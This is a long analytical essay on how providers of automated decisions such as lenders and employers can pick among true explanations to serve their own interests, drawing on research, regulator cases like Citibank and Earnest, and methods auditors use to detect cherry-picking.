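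Guessing puts some people at a disadvantage even when the lender guesses well. Harding and colleagues suggest that a speaker who is unsure which decision a listener faces could weight each possible decision by its likelihood. Suppose the lender correctly estimates that 90 percent of refused applicants want to reapply and 10 percent have an error in their file. If it sends everyone the letter that is best on average, that letter may give advice about reapplying, which would not help the one applicant in ten who needs to find an error.

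Investigating applicants can violate their privacy as well as embarrass them. Barocas and colleagues draw on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the information's social setting. Someone may tell friends online about a new baby or an aging parent without expecting a lender to read it. These facts would help a kind lender decide whether to recommend a new job, but they would also help a lender with worse motives work out who is too busy to complain.

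An applicant who finds the complete model overwhelming might still reasonably prefer to tell the lender about her life and get one tailored instruction, as clients confide in lawyers. But unlike a lawyer, a lender has no legal duty to act in her interest.

Barocas and colleagues therefore suspect that the answer depends less on the quality of the explanation than on the decision maker's power and the constraints on it. Pettit's theory supports this, because it implies that a person who gets the same advice, based on the same private facts, is freer if the adviser is not allowed to use those facts against her.

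### Whether the power to refuse is the real problem

The choice of explanation may seem trivial compared with the refusal. An applicant who is denied a loan cares what the lender's letter says only because the lender can refuse her again.

The second power depends on the first, because people do not rearrange their lives on the advice of a lender they do not need. But the second can have larger effects. When the applicant with the wrong start date is refused, she loses one loan, which another lender might give her. A letter about income may lead her to pursue a raise for several years when she did not need one to qualify.

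The choice of explanation can also affect parts of a person's life that the decision does not. Pamuk imagines a child protection agency whose software tells parents how to keep their child or get them back. The advice could be to keep the house clean, quit alcohol or move to a new home. Parents would have little choice but to follow it, even if it made no sense to them. The agency could already remove the child, but selecting the advice also lets it influence how the family lives.

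Human officials can give this kind of advice too. Pamuk thinks automated advice is more worrying because parents have nobody to argue with and because the link between the advice and the result may not make intuitive sense. Also, when people follow the advice, they make the system's predictions more accurate, which makes the system harder to reform.

The objection is right that an applicant who receives a selective explanation may still be better off than one who receives none. Explanations create a new power, but they don't necessarily increase the lender's power overall, since they also give applicants something to act on. The balance probably differs from case to case, and nobody has measured it.

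### Whether silence gives the lender away

Under premise 4, the recipient cannot see the alternatives, but a result in economics suggests she may not need to. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods may be unable to hide it, because buyers will draw conclusions from their silence.

Suppose used cars come in five equally common grades, worth $2,000, $4,000, $6,000, $8,000 and $10,000. Every seller has a certificate stating the car's grade, which they can show or hide but cannot forge.

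1. If all sellers hide their certificates, buyers offer the average value of $6,000.
2. Sellers of the two best grades can get more than that by showing their certificates, so they do.
3. Buyers realize that a hidden certificate now means one of the three lowest grades, and they offer $4,000.
4. Sellers of $6,000 cars now show their certificates, and the offer for the remaining cars drops to $3,000.
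5. Sellers of $4,000 cars show theirs. Only the worst cars are left, and buyers offer $2,000 for them.

By the end, buyers learn as much from a hidden certificate as from a visible one. A skeptical applicant might likewise assume that the lender has left out whatever would embarrass it most. The 65-year-old who reads only about debt would conclude that age counted, so the bank would gain nothing by leaving it out of the explanation.

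The result depends on buyers knowing that each car has a certificate and what it might say, but an applicant who receives a refusal letter usually does not know what the lender could have disclosed. Barocas and colleagues point out that she may not even know that length of employment affected the decision, in which case she cannot notice that the letter omits it.

Sellers can also easily show the whole certificate, whereas lenders keep notices short. If a model uses 20 features and the notice gives four reasons, at least 16 features go unmentioned even if the lender is honest. There are 4,845 ways to pick four features from 20. If age is missing from such a list, that is weak evidence that the lender is hiding it.

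Two further conditions are doubtful. Buyers know what a seller would hide because they know that every seller wants a high price, but an applicant may not know whether the lender wants her to come back or go away, so she may not know what it would hide. Buyers can also punish silence by offering less, which prompts the owners of good cars to speak up in the second step. A refused applicant has no offer to lower, so a lender with nothing to hide has little reason to prove it to her.

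The reasoning could still work for a single question that everyone knows about. If every refusal form had a box marked "we did not consider your age", and lenders could tick it truthfully at no cost, an empty box would be strong evidence that the lender had considered age. Without something like that, assuming the worst is a poor guide. Some older applicants would spend money contesting decisions in which age played no part, and the applicant with the wrong start date would probably not think of a clerical error.

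Premise 4 therefore holds despite the objection. A skeptic knows that the lender could have written other letters, but not what they would have contained. Her skepticism makes the selection less covert, which gives the lender less scope to manipulate her, but the lender still dominates her because it can still choose the letter.

### A right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, describes what people lose when they cannot get the explanations they need. The loss is of "informed self-advocacy", which consists of three abilities:

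- Representation is the ability to have one's interests and values taken into account when others make the rules.
- Agency is the ability to plan and act so as to meet the rules.
- Accountability is the ability to get mistakes and unfairness corrected.

One of Vredenburgh's examples is Washington, D.C., which introduced a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to help identify poorly performing teachers. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why. They could not correct an error in the reasoning, and their colleagues could not learn how to avoid the same result.

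On Vredenburgh's account, a right limits someone's discretion. It has to protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only a tolerable burden. A right to explanation meets these conditions in institutions that people cannot realistically avoid and that have power over their prospects. The right must also oblige decision makers to explain, because they would keep too much control if they could choose when to do so.

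The same reasoning applies to the choice among explanations. If any true explanation satisfied the right to an explanation, the lender would have to explain but could still pick whichever explanation it liked. How far the right limits that choice therefore depends on what it requires people to receive.

Vredenburgh proposes a high-level description of the rules and the reasons for them, along with general information about what causes people to meet them. The Australian government's system for detecting welfare overpayments, for example, spread a person's income evenly over the year. A seasonal worker who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the rest would appear to earn $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had no work and needed benefits. Once campaigns had publicized the method, people could correct mistaken debts without knowing the details of their own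 case.

Explaining the rules limits the provider's power because everyone gets the same explanation, not one tailored to them. The provider still has some power because it can choose between fair high-level descriptions of the same loan formula, such as "We favor people with stable jobs" and "We favor people with higher incomes." Vredenburgh acknowledges the worry that simplified accounts of complex systems could give people an illusion of understanding.

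Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Vredenburgh's right is narrower than its name suggests, since it does not apply when the stakes are low. Vredenburgh also accepts that an explanation is little help in overturning a decision that cannot be appealed.

The proposal includes free experts, similar to the caseworkers who help people deal with welfare offices. Vredenburgh supports this with the example of Kyle Behm, the job applicant with bipolar disorder. Behm learned from a friend that he had scored "red" on a personality test, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a complaint. Most people in his position have no lawyer in the family and would probably not have complained.

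An expert who advises many people can also see patterns that no single recipient can. A 65-year-old with a letter about debt can only suspect that age played a part, but an adviser who has seen 50 such letters, many of them sent to older people who owe very little, has a reason to ask the bank about it.

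## Whose interests the choice serves

Premise 5 is that providers' interests may differ from recipients'. For example, a bank that counts age against older applicants would prefer that they not ask about it, and a letter that mentions only debt makes them less likely to ask. A lender has power over applicants whether or not their interests differ, but how we should expect it to use that power depends on what it wants.

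### Shared and opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues' contrast between cooperative and adversarial settings depends on whether the two sides want the same thing. Engineers debugging their own model gain nothing from an explanation that hides a flaw. A bank that has refused a loan knows the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision, so it has an incentive to give her one that provides no grounds for doing so.

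Many settings fall somewhere in between.

| Setting | What both sides want | What they may disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | A model that works | Very little |
| Medical decision support | The right diagnosis | The cost of treatment, and who is to blame for mistakes |
| Lending | Loans that borrowers repay | Interest rates and claims of discrimination |
| Hiring | A good match for the job | Claims of discrimination, and how much help rejected applicants should get |
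| Public benefits | Correct payments | Budgets and official mistakes |

Bordt and colleagues treat medicine as a cooperative setting only "to a degree". A company that sells a program for detecting skin cancer works closely with the doctors who use it, and both gain if the program's explanations are clear. But if the program misses a tumor, the patient will want to know whether it was at fault, and the company may prefer an explanation that points to a blurry photograph.

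A lender's interests only partly match an applicant's. The lender earns money from people who repay, so it has a reason to tell our applicant how to become a better risk. It also has a reason to help the applicant with the wrong start date, because it is turning away a good customer by mistake. But it may not want to mention a cheaper loan, or to tell an older applicant that age affected the decision.

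Sometimes the applicant's aims conflict with good lending. If length of employment only indicates reliability, staying in a job just to qualify benefits the applicant but not the lender. The same lender can therefore be cooperative about one question and adversarial about another.

In hiring, whether an employer benefits from giving applicants useful advice depends largely on the labor market. An employer that cannot find enough programmers gains by telling people to learn Python. One that has already filled the job gains almost nothing by helping the people it rejected, and they could use any reason it gives in a complaint.

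A benefits agency exists to pay people who qualify and makes no profit from refusing a claim, but it has a budget to keep to and may not want to admit its mistakes. An agency with a faulty method, such as the Australian income averaging described earlier, could truthfully explain a debt by citing the claimant's earnings and leave out how it had spread them over the year. Bordt and colleagues also note that people cannot go elsewhere when a public authority makes the decision.

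### What a provider might gain

Goethals and colleagues sort providers' possible motives into three groups: avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and making a profit. In their scenarios, the explanations are technically correct, and the provider knowingly picks the one that serves its interests.

The best-studied way to avoid liability is fairwashing, or using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Suppose a bank lends mainly to one demographic group for no good reason. It could tell a rejected applicant from another group that twice the income would have been enough to get the loan, without mentioning that belonging to the favored group would also have been enough.

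The bank can do this for all its letters with one setting. DiCE, one of the counterfactual programs in the Australian Credit comparison, lets its user list the features that may appear in an explanation. Once the bank takes demographic features off the list, no counterfactual will reveal the discrimination. A conscientious developer might choose the same setting, because applicants cannot act on advice to change features such as their age.

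Providers can also use explanations to shift blame. After a crash, the maker of a self-driving car could blame another driver's mistake and not mention a design flaw that also contributed. This would be unfair to the other driver and could leave the flaw in every other car of the same model.

To illustrate how explanations can promote beliefs, Goethals and colleagues imagine an organization with a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate, based on factors including their language skills, employment and government support. The organization favors stricter entry requirements, so it publicizes the influence of language and employment and plays down that of government support. People who hear this may mistake a selective description of the model for a fact about immigrants.

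A provider can also choose explanations that favor the applicants it wants. Suppose two people have the same income, time in the job and debt as our applicant, so the loan formula gives both of them 7 points. The lender likes the first and tells him that one more year in his job would have been enough. It thinks the second is too old to be worth having as a customer, and tells her that she would have needed to earn $15,000 more. Both statements are true, and anyone who checks only the lender's decisions will find no discrimination, because the model scored the two people identically. But a year later he may have a loan while she is still looking for better pay, unaware that another year in her job would also have been enough.

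The third motive is profit. A clinic could choose explanations of a diagnosis that favor expensive treatments, while an insurer could choose ones that favor cheap treatments. An online platform could give each group of users explanations that fit what they already believe, to keep them on the site.

Some providers will choose explanations for unselfish reasons, for example to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. Goethals and colleagues doubt that unregulated companies should make that choice, even when they mean well.

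### Advertising beside explanations

Companies rarely explain automated decisions to consumers, and a key reason may be that they have found no way to make money from doing so. Greene and colleagues describe one possible way in detail, an "explanation platform" that would sell advertising space next to each explanation.

Suppose an employer's software rejects someone who would have got an interview if her CV had included Python. The platform would work as follows.

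1. The employer picks this explanation and sends it to the platform, possibly with data about the applicant.
2. Advertisers bid for the chance to reach her, in an auction that lasts no more than a tenth of a second.
3. She sees the rejection, the explanation and the winner's ad, which might be for a Python course.
4. The employer and the platform share what the advertiser pays.

Advertisers pay more to reach people who are about to buy something, and someone who has just learned that she needs Python may be about to buy a course. Debt consolidation firms and bankruptcy lawyers could want to reach someone who has just been refused a loan.

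Greene and colleagues estimated the revenue from average prices and click rates for online ads. They put refused US credit card applications at 15.1 million a year. If 2.56 percent of those applicants clicked on an ad and each click earned $3.44, the ads would bring in $1.33 million, or about nine cents per refused application. Ads shown to successful applicants would add $270,000, for a total of about $1.6 million. The corresponding estimates are $2.26 million for US college admissions and about $150,000 for job applications to Google. These sums are small for such large operations.

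A provider could earn more by choosing explanations for their advertising value. In another of Greene and colleagues' examples, a rejected applicant named Sally could have got an interview if she had known Python or had an MBA from a top business school. Learning Python would be much easier for her, but if business schools pay more for ads, the employer earns more by telling her about the MBA.

Greene and colleagues simulated such choices with the German Credit data. They assumed that ads linked to four features (property, housing, telephone and employment) earned ten times as much per click as other ads. They then scaled the results up to 75.5 million US credit card applications a year.

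| Lender's strategy | Yearly ad revenue |
|---|---|
| Use the software's standard settings | $4.5 million |
| Prefer explanations that name expensive features | $9.4 million |
| Add an unnecessary expensive feature to explanations | $11.2 million |
| Refuse more applicants | $14.7 million |
| Refuse more applicants and add unnecessary features | $45.1 million |

The size of these increases depends heavily on the assumed price difference. The simulation also ignores what a lender loses by refusing good customers, as Greene and colleagues acknowledge. Under their assumptions, a refusal whose explanation names an expensive feature earns an average of 88 cents (2.56 percent of $34.40). It would make no sense for a lender to give up $1,400 in interest from a borrower to earn 88 cents. But once it has refused someone, switching to a more lucrative explanation costs it almost nothing and earns 79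 cents more. Rejecting extra people makes more sense for a recruiter that advertises jobs it never intends to fill, which Greene and colleagues also consider possible.

Greene and colleagues call ad-funded explanations a double-edged sword. Ads could pay for explanations that people would otherwise never get. This would especially help job seekers, most of whom receive little or no feedback. But many people think organizations owe explanations as a form of respect, and selling ad space treats those explanations as a source of income. Greene and colleagues ask whether a monetized explanation is a contradiction in terms, and leave the question open.

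An ad would do less harm if its price did not influence the explanation. In the basic design, the employer picks the explanation before the auction starts, but it can still learn from past auctions which explanations earn the most. Greene and colleagues also consider letting the bids determine the explanation directly, though they expect most organizations making high-stakes decisions would not allow it.

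### Explanation hacking

A provider can end up with explanations that serve its interests without intending to. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh compare explanation hacking with p-hacking, which scientists may do "intentionally, or not". If a scientist tests 20 unrelated false hypotheses, each with a 5 percent chance of looking true, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will look true, and she may sincerely believe the one she publishes.

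Something similar could happen when a lender sets up explanation software. Suppose the first batch of letters often mentions age. A manager objects that applicants can do nothing about their age, so the team changes the settings. The next batch mentions obscure account details, which confuse customers, so the team tries again. The third batch mentions debt and income, and the team stops because everyone likes it. Each change had a respectable reason and nobody meant to hide anything, but the letters no longer mention age.

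Practitioners seem to have few rules that would prevent this, since most people in Krishna and colleagues' follow-up study had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Hinns and colleagues point out that a provider, such as a lender, can also look through the available explanations first and then announce a reasonable criterion that ranks its favorite at the top.

The comparison with p-hacking is imperfect, because a hacked explanation can be true, whereas p-hacked findings are often false. But even a true explanation loses its value as evidence when it has been hacked. If the lender would have found an innocent-looking explanation whatever its model was like, the applicant can't use that explanation to judge whether the model is fair. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh add that a company could give different audiences mutually exclusive explanations.

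Limiting this problem to counterfactuals seems too narrow, because a lender can also rerun SHAP with new background data, or change the comparison group, until it gets a result it likes.

### Why misuse might be rare

A provider that misuses explanations risks its reputation. Greene and colleagues accept that companies must consider how poor explanations affect people's trust if they want to stay in business. Bordt and colleagues say that a provider has an incentive to be truthful if people can test its explanations and will keep dealing with it, but may have none in a one-time exchange.

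A rejected job applicant may never deal with the employer again. A loan applicant is more likely to return, but she can test only part of what the lender told her. If our applicant raises her income to $45,000, changes nothing else and gets another refusal, she knows the advice was bad and can warn others. Alice followed Bob's selective explanation and got her loan, so as far as she knows, she has nothing to complain about. Reputation therefore discourages advice that fails more than it discourages advice that works but conceals something.

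Competition has a similar weakness. People usually compare lenders by their interest rates, before they have seen any refusal letters. Greene and colleagues suggest that companies might compete on explanations, as some technology companies do on privacy. That could work only if customers could tell a full explanation from a selective one.

A lender that gives false reasons may have to pay a penalty, which discourages lying. But a lender that truthfully reveals a discriminatory reason may face a lawsuit, and that risk encourages it to choose carefully among true explanations, or to give none if the law allows that.

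A stronger argument for expecting restraint is that many providers have little to gain from tailoring explanations. It takes staff time, and a lender with a fair model and no ads to sell may see no point in it. Such a lender will probably leave its software on the standard settings, though its explanations may still be poor because of neglect.

### What regulators have found

Much of the research shows only that misuse is possible. Goethals and colleagues' scenarios are imagined, and the explanation platform is a proposal. Researchers have shown that a dishonest provider could tamper with a model or its data to make explanation software give misleading results. Regulators provide the best evidence of what lenders have actually done.

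Citibank is the clearest case. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2023) against the bank, employees reviewing store credit card applications discriminated against people they took to be Armenian from at least 2015 through 2021. They looked for surnames ending in -ian or -yan, especially among applicants from around Glendale, California, and often refused these applicants on suspicion of fraud. Supervisors told staff not to discuss this in writing or on recorded phone lines.

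Some did so anyway. In 2016 an employee who was about to refuse such an applicant wrote to a colleague, "gimme some reasons I can use". The colleague suggested several, and the employee settled on possible credit abuse. In 2018 another employee asked managers how to document refusals, since the bank could not tell customers it had refused them because they lived in Glendale.

The CFPB said the credit abuse reason "essentially blamed the applicant for the denial", so the false reasons served two of the motives that Goethals and colleagues describe, hiding discrimination and shifting blame. Citibank neither admitted nor denied the findings. The order required it to pay a $24.5 million penalty and $1.4 million in compensation to applicants.

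This case shows that a lender's staff can have a motive to misstate reasons and can act on it for years. But people, not a model, made these decisions, and the CFPB found that the reasons they gave were pretexts, whereas the argument about explanations concerns true reasons.

A more recent case does involve models. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The office alleges that employees who refused applicants had to pick from a drop-down menu of reasons. At various times the menu lacked some of the educational factors that Earnest's models used, such as the default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. If the real reason was missing, employees picked another one. When the software failed to generate a specific reason, an employee with no insight into the model had to work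 out why it had refused the applicant.

Earnest denies the allegations, and the office does not claim that anyone designed the menu to conceal something. But the gap could still have concealed the role of the college default rate, which the office also alleges penalized Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. An applicant whose notice gave a different reason would not have known to ask about the rate.

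Carelessness may be more widespread than this one case suggests. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025) describes examinations of car lenders, some of whose models used more than a thousand variables. The lenders had not checked whether their methods of selecting reasons produced accurate ones, and examiners told them to start. The CFPB withholds the number of lenders to protect their anonymity, so the findings don't show how common the problem is. They also contain no sign that the lenders chose reasons to suit themselves.

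The legal deterrent has weakened since then, at least at the federal level. The CFPB ended its order against Citibank in October 2025 and waived any alleged noncompliance, according to its *Citibank, N.A.* page. By then the bank had paid the penalty and made the required payments to applicants. The law firm Frost Brown Todd, in *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, presents the Earnest settlement of July 2025 as an example of states enforcing the law while federal enforcement shrinks.

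Premise 5 requires only that providers' interests may differ from recipients', and the Citibank case is enough to support it. It is harder to tell how often providers exploit the choice among true explanations. None of these three records describes a lender doing so, but that is weak evidence that lenders do not, because the practice can be hard to detect. At Citibank, employees left messages asking one another for reasons, and the CFPB could compare refusal rates by surname. But a lender need only remove age from its software's list of permitted features once. Every letter it sends afterwards can be true, and it can say that it wanted to give applicants advice they could use.

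## What an outside auditor can check

If a lender removes age from the list of features its explanation software may use, no single applicant is likely to notice. Auditors, who could be regulators, consultants or journalists, might notice, and some of them can see code and data that applicants never will.

Auditors who can query the model, by submitting invented applications and seeing the decisions, can easily check whether an explanation is true. Suppose the lender told our applicant that an income of $45,000 would have been enough. The auditors enter her details with that income, and if the model approves her, the explanation is true. It is much harder to check whether the lender passed over a better explanation, and auditors first need to know what "better" means.

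### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues start from the models and explanation methods that a provider uses. Call the set of models F and the set of methods M. Applying a method A to a model f for a person x gives one explanation, A(f, x). Everything the provider could produce for that person in this way forms the set of admissible explanations:

E(x) = {A(f, x) : f in F, A in M}

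Many methods make random choices, so the same software can give a different result each time it runs. The definition therefore counts each random seed, the number that fixes those choices, as a separate method.

A utility function u(x, e) then scores each explanation e in the set. The scores put the explanations in order, best first, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. Reporting e is cherry-picking if

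rank(e) > 1

In other words, it is cherry-picking to report any explanation except the one ranked first.

In the example of Bob and Alice, Bob had said he preferred explanations that change fewer features, so his utility function is minus the number of features changed. He cherry-picked by giving Alice the explanation about income and years of work, which scores −2, and withholding the higher-scoring one about gender, which scores −1.

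The definition of cherry-picking does not mention intent, so it also covers a clerk who copies the wrong line from a printout. Auditors who find a badly ranked explanation have therefore not yet shown that anyone meant to hide something.

Hinns and colleagues also assume that the provider's procedure is sound and that the provider fixed it without looking at the results. They do not ask whether it is fair. If Bob had announced from the start that his explanations would never mention gender, the explanation about gender would have been inadmissible, and giving Alice the other one would not have counted as cherry-picking. A bank that openly excludes age from its explanations can therefore pass this test with every letter it sends. But auditors who can read the bank's settings will see that age is missing and can ask why.

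### Full access to the procedure

What auditors can establish depends on how much of the procedure they can see.

| Access | What the auditors have | What they can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | The models, methods, criterion and random seeds, as the provider states them | Whether each explanation ranks first under the stated procedure |
| Partial procedure | Some of these, such as the code without the seeds | Whether the explanations could plausibly have come from the procedure |
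| Explanations only | Explanations that recipients have pooled | Very little, unless they know the model is simple |

Hinns and colleagues tested full access on the Adult dataset, which uses records from the 1994 US census to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Their model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. DiCE generated ten explanations for each person, each with a different seed. The imagined provider avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status, but did not disclose this rule.

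In one test the stated criterion was straight-line distance, and ten cases were enough to show that some of the reported explanations were farther from the person's actual details than others in the set. In another test the stated criterion was the number of features changed. There were no discrepancies in the first ten cases, but there were eight in the first 100.

Ties help explain the difference, because two explanations often change the same number of features but are rarely at exactly the same distance. If an explanation that changes only someone's sex ties with one that changes only their working hours, reporting either one satisfies the criterion. Hinns and colleagues regard frequent ties as a reason to doubt the criterion, so auditors can object to it without first finding a discrepancy.

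Sample size also matters. If 8 percent of cases contain a discrepancy, a random sample of ten has a 43 percent chance of containing none. Auditors would have to check 36 cases to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

Proving cherry-picking takes much less work than ruling it out. An auditor needs to find only one higher-ranked explanation to prove that the reported one was not first, but must check the whole set of explanations to rule this out. Checking them all is easy with ten explanations per person, but real sets can be enormous.

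### When details are missing

Auditors with only partial access lack some of what they need to reconstruct the set of admissible explanations. The lender might share its code but not its random seeds, or it might keep the model private and only answer queries. Without the seeds, auditors cannot be sure they have seen all the admissible explanations, because the next run of the software could produce a new one.

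Auditors might compare the quality of the reported explanations with that of explanations from their own runs, because a provider that passes over better explanations should report worse ones on average.

Hinns and colleagues found that this does not work well. They varied the seed for the model 50 times and the seed for DiCE 50 times. For each seed, they generated explanations for the same 500 people, once with every feature open to change and once with the sensitive features excluded. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the explanations that excluded sensitive features changed fewer features on average, and so looked better by that measure. DiCE stops at the first change that works, and giving it fewer features to choose from can prevent unnecessary changes.

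The same was true of two other measures, distance and how realistic the changed person would be. Changing the seed often shifted the averages as much as excluding the sensitive features did, and switching to another version of DiCE shifted them even more. Whether an average is good or poor is therefore only weak evidence about cherry-picking. The experiment used one type of model and software that searches only loosely for small changes. Results from a more thorough search would probably vary less.

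### When auditors have only the explanations

Suppose that people refused by the same lender compare their letters, knowing nothing about how the lender wrote them. Hinns and colleagues prove that the group cannot detect cherry-picking if there are no restrictions on the models, the methods or the criterion. Every conceivable explanation is then admissible, because some model and some method would produce it. To tell whether the lender cherry-picked, the group would have to determine whether any of these explanations ranks above the one in the letter, which they cannot do without knowing how the lender ranks explanations.

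The group may not even be able to tell whether the explanations describe the model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, study auditors who receive the data, decisions and explanations of randomly chosen people but cannot submit cases of their own. Many explanations, including LIME's, implicitly cover a region of similar people. Auditors test such an explanation by checking whether it correctly predicts the decisions for other people in its region, so their sample must include such people.

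Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of cases required grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of people in the region. If an explanation covers one applicant in 10,000, the group will need about 10,000 letters to find one other person it applies to, and a test needs more than one. In a dataset they constructed to show how small regions can get, a linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is about one person in 1.2 billion.

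Explanations may be easier to check on real data, and some explanations of small tables of data apply to enough people that they can be tested. SHAP does not fit the framework, because its values do not come with a region where they apply. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg still conclude that in complex settings, groups of recipients cannot verify explanations by pooling them, so someone needs access to the model.

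### What simple models reveal

Auditors can learn much more from explanations if they know that the model is simple. In an example from Hinns and colleagues, a model approves people of one gender only if they earn more than 50,000, and people of the other gender only if they earn 50,000 or less. A refused applicant of the first gender is told that a higher income would have been enough, and a refused applicant of the second is told that a lower income would have been. In a linear model, extra income moves everyone's score in the same direction. If the lender says its model is linear, an auditor can use these two explanations to prove that at least one of them did not come from the model the lender described.

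The general version of this result uses the VC dimension, which measures how complicated the decisions of a family of models can be. It is the largest number of cases that can be chosen so that, for every possible combination of approvals and refusals, some model in the family produces that combination. For linear models with two features, it is three. If the explanations imply a pattern too complicated for the stated family, something in the lender's account is wrong. This gives auditors a reason to demand more access, but it does not show that the lender withheld a better explanation from either applicant.

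With a linear model, auditors can even use honest explanations to work out the alternatives. The three counterfactuals that would let our applicant work out the loan formula would let auditors do the same, and they could then calculate every other change that would have been enough. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) prove in *XAudit* that a single counterfactual shows whether a linear model uses a given feature, if it is the nearest one in straight-line distance. For our applicant, the nearest change was about $4,300 more income, eight more months in the job and $2,100 less debt. In units of $10,000 and one year, that is 0.43, 0.64 and −0.21, in the same proportions as the formula's weights of 2, 3 and −1. If the formula ignored debt, the nearest change would leave her debt unchanged.

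Banks have long used simple linear scorecards, mostly by custom. Hinns and colleagues note that the main European laws on data protection and AI do not limit how complex a model can be, so auditors cannot assume a model will be simple.

### What a successful rerun proves

Auditors with full access can rerun the stated procedure and check whether it produces the same letters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of explanations that trace a model's behavior to its internal parts, holds that an audit is worth commissioning because two auditors will reach the same conclusion. A rerun meets this standard because anyone using the same code, data and seeds should get the same result.

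But the result shows only that the lender could have produced the letters in the way it described. Suppose the lender states that it counts $10,000 and one year as one unit each and reports the smallest total change. For our applicant, the rerun gives one more year in the job, which matches her letter. It would match whether the lender settled on those units before it saw any applications or chose them after comparing the letters that several different units would produce, because the code, the seeds and the letter are the same in both cases.

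Hinns and colleagues therefore distinguish between checking that a provider followed its stated procedure and checking that it disclosed everything it tried. Auditors with full access can do the first, but the second requires other evidence, such as internal messages like those at Citibank or proof that the provider committed to the procedure in advance.

Auditors with access to the model can generate their own explanations, so they can see alternatives that the recipient cannot. But they usually can't tell which alternatives the lender looked at or why it chose the one it sent.

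### Testing decisions instead of explanations

Bordt and colleagues argue that auditors in this position should ignore the provider's explanations. Auditors need to query the model even to check whether the explanations have anything to do with it. But if they can query it, they can test its decisions directly for whatever worries them, using data and fairness measures they choose themselves. Given the lender's incentives, its explanations are unlikely to reveal discrimination.

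In Alice's case, auditors could resubmit her application with only the gender changed. If the model approves it, they know that gender affected the decision, even if Bob gave her a different reason.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) applies a test of this kind to whole sets of decisions. The software scores each candidate twice, once as they are and once with sex, race and age set to the values of the advantaged groups. One candidate from the Adult data, which stood in for hiring records, scored 28 points and was rejected. With the three features changed, the same candidate scored 66, enough to advance.

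The software also lists reasons, which were less exact. It attributed about 10 points to sex, 7 to age and 5 to race, leaving more than 16 of the 38 points unexplained. The reasons come from a simplified linear version of the model, whereas the two scores come from the model itself. This supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to rely on the decisions.

Direct tests are also incomplete. Barach's test covers only the features the auditors list. The model Barach trained for the study selected women at 8 percent of the rate for men. Reversing every decision the test flagged raised this to 45 percent. Much of the remaining difference came from features such as education and working hours, which the test treats as legitimate but which are correlated with sex.

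Auditors who query a model learn only how that model behaves, so they need some assurance that the same model decides real cases. Yadav and colleagues suggest having the provider give the model to a trusted third party. Bordt and colleagues call for more research on which legal requirements auditors can check with queries alone. Auditors who also have the source code and training data can confirm that the lender's explanation software works properly, but they still have no correct explanation to compare its output with. They may also lack the staff to examine a system that a large team built.

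Whether auditors should ignore explanations depends on how much they trust the provider. Yadav and colleagues trained decision trees on the Adult dataset and counted how many queries it took to discover that a tree used gender. For one tree, it took an average of 11 queries when each decision came with a truthful explanation, compared with 248 when they had no explanations and tested random pairs of people who differed only in gender.

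If the provider may be lying, checking its explanations can require more test cases than auditing the model without them. Suppose that changing a feature alters the decision for one applicant in 100. Testing 300 random applicants gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one whose decision changes. An anchor explanation from the provider would give a range of cases and how often the model makes the same decision within it. Verifying that frequency to within one percentage point, with the same confidence, takes more than 18,000 cases by the standard formula that Yadav and colleagues use.

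CFPB examiners have used both approaches. At credit card lenders, they analyzed decisions directly and found that Black and Hispanic applicants had worse outcomes in both approvals and pricing. They then built alternative models that appeared to reduce the disparities while predicting about as well as the lenders' own. At the car lenders, they had to look at how the companies selected the reasons in their notices, because US law requires those reasons to be accurate. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew the circulars it had cited on this point, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the statutory duty to give reasons remained.

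### Reasons for the individual case

Applicants may need a lender's explanations even if auditors do not. Auditors could test the model thoroughly without discovering a wrong start date in one applicant's file, because the mistake is not in the model. The applicant might recognize it.

Vredenburgh begins *The Right to Explanation* with Josef K., the character in Franz Kafka's *The Trial* who never learns what crime he is accused of. Even if auditors had examined that court's verdicts and found no bias against any group, Josef K. would still be unable to defend himself or know what he should have done differently.

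The case for audits is that individuals are badly placed to police the organizations that judge them. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, observe that individual rights in privacy law have historically put an unreasonable burden on the average person, and they ask in their subtitle whether people need a "right to better decisions" instead. An audit that gets a lender to stop counting age against people helps every older applicant, including those who would never have complained.

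Cordasco and Véliz argue in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics* that an explanation helps people stand up for themselves only if it is reliable and someone can check it independently. When the decision maker has to discover the right criteria along the way, they argue, meeting both conditions makes decisions less accurate. They conclude that people's interest in standing up for themselves cannot by itself justify a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may justify one in particular cases. Their objection probably applies more to hiring a manager than to approving a loan, where the lender knows in advance that it wants to be repaid.

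The requirement that someone can check the explanation is also a reason not to replace explanations with audits. An applicant cannot query the lender's model, so she depends on auditors to confirm that the explanation in her letter is true. She, in turn, can tell them whether the facts in her file are correct.

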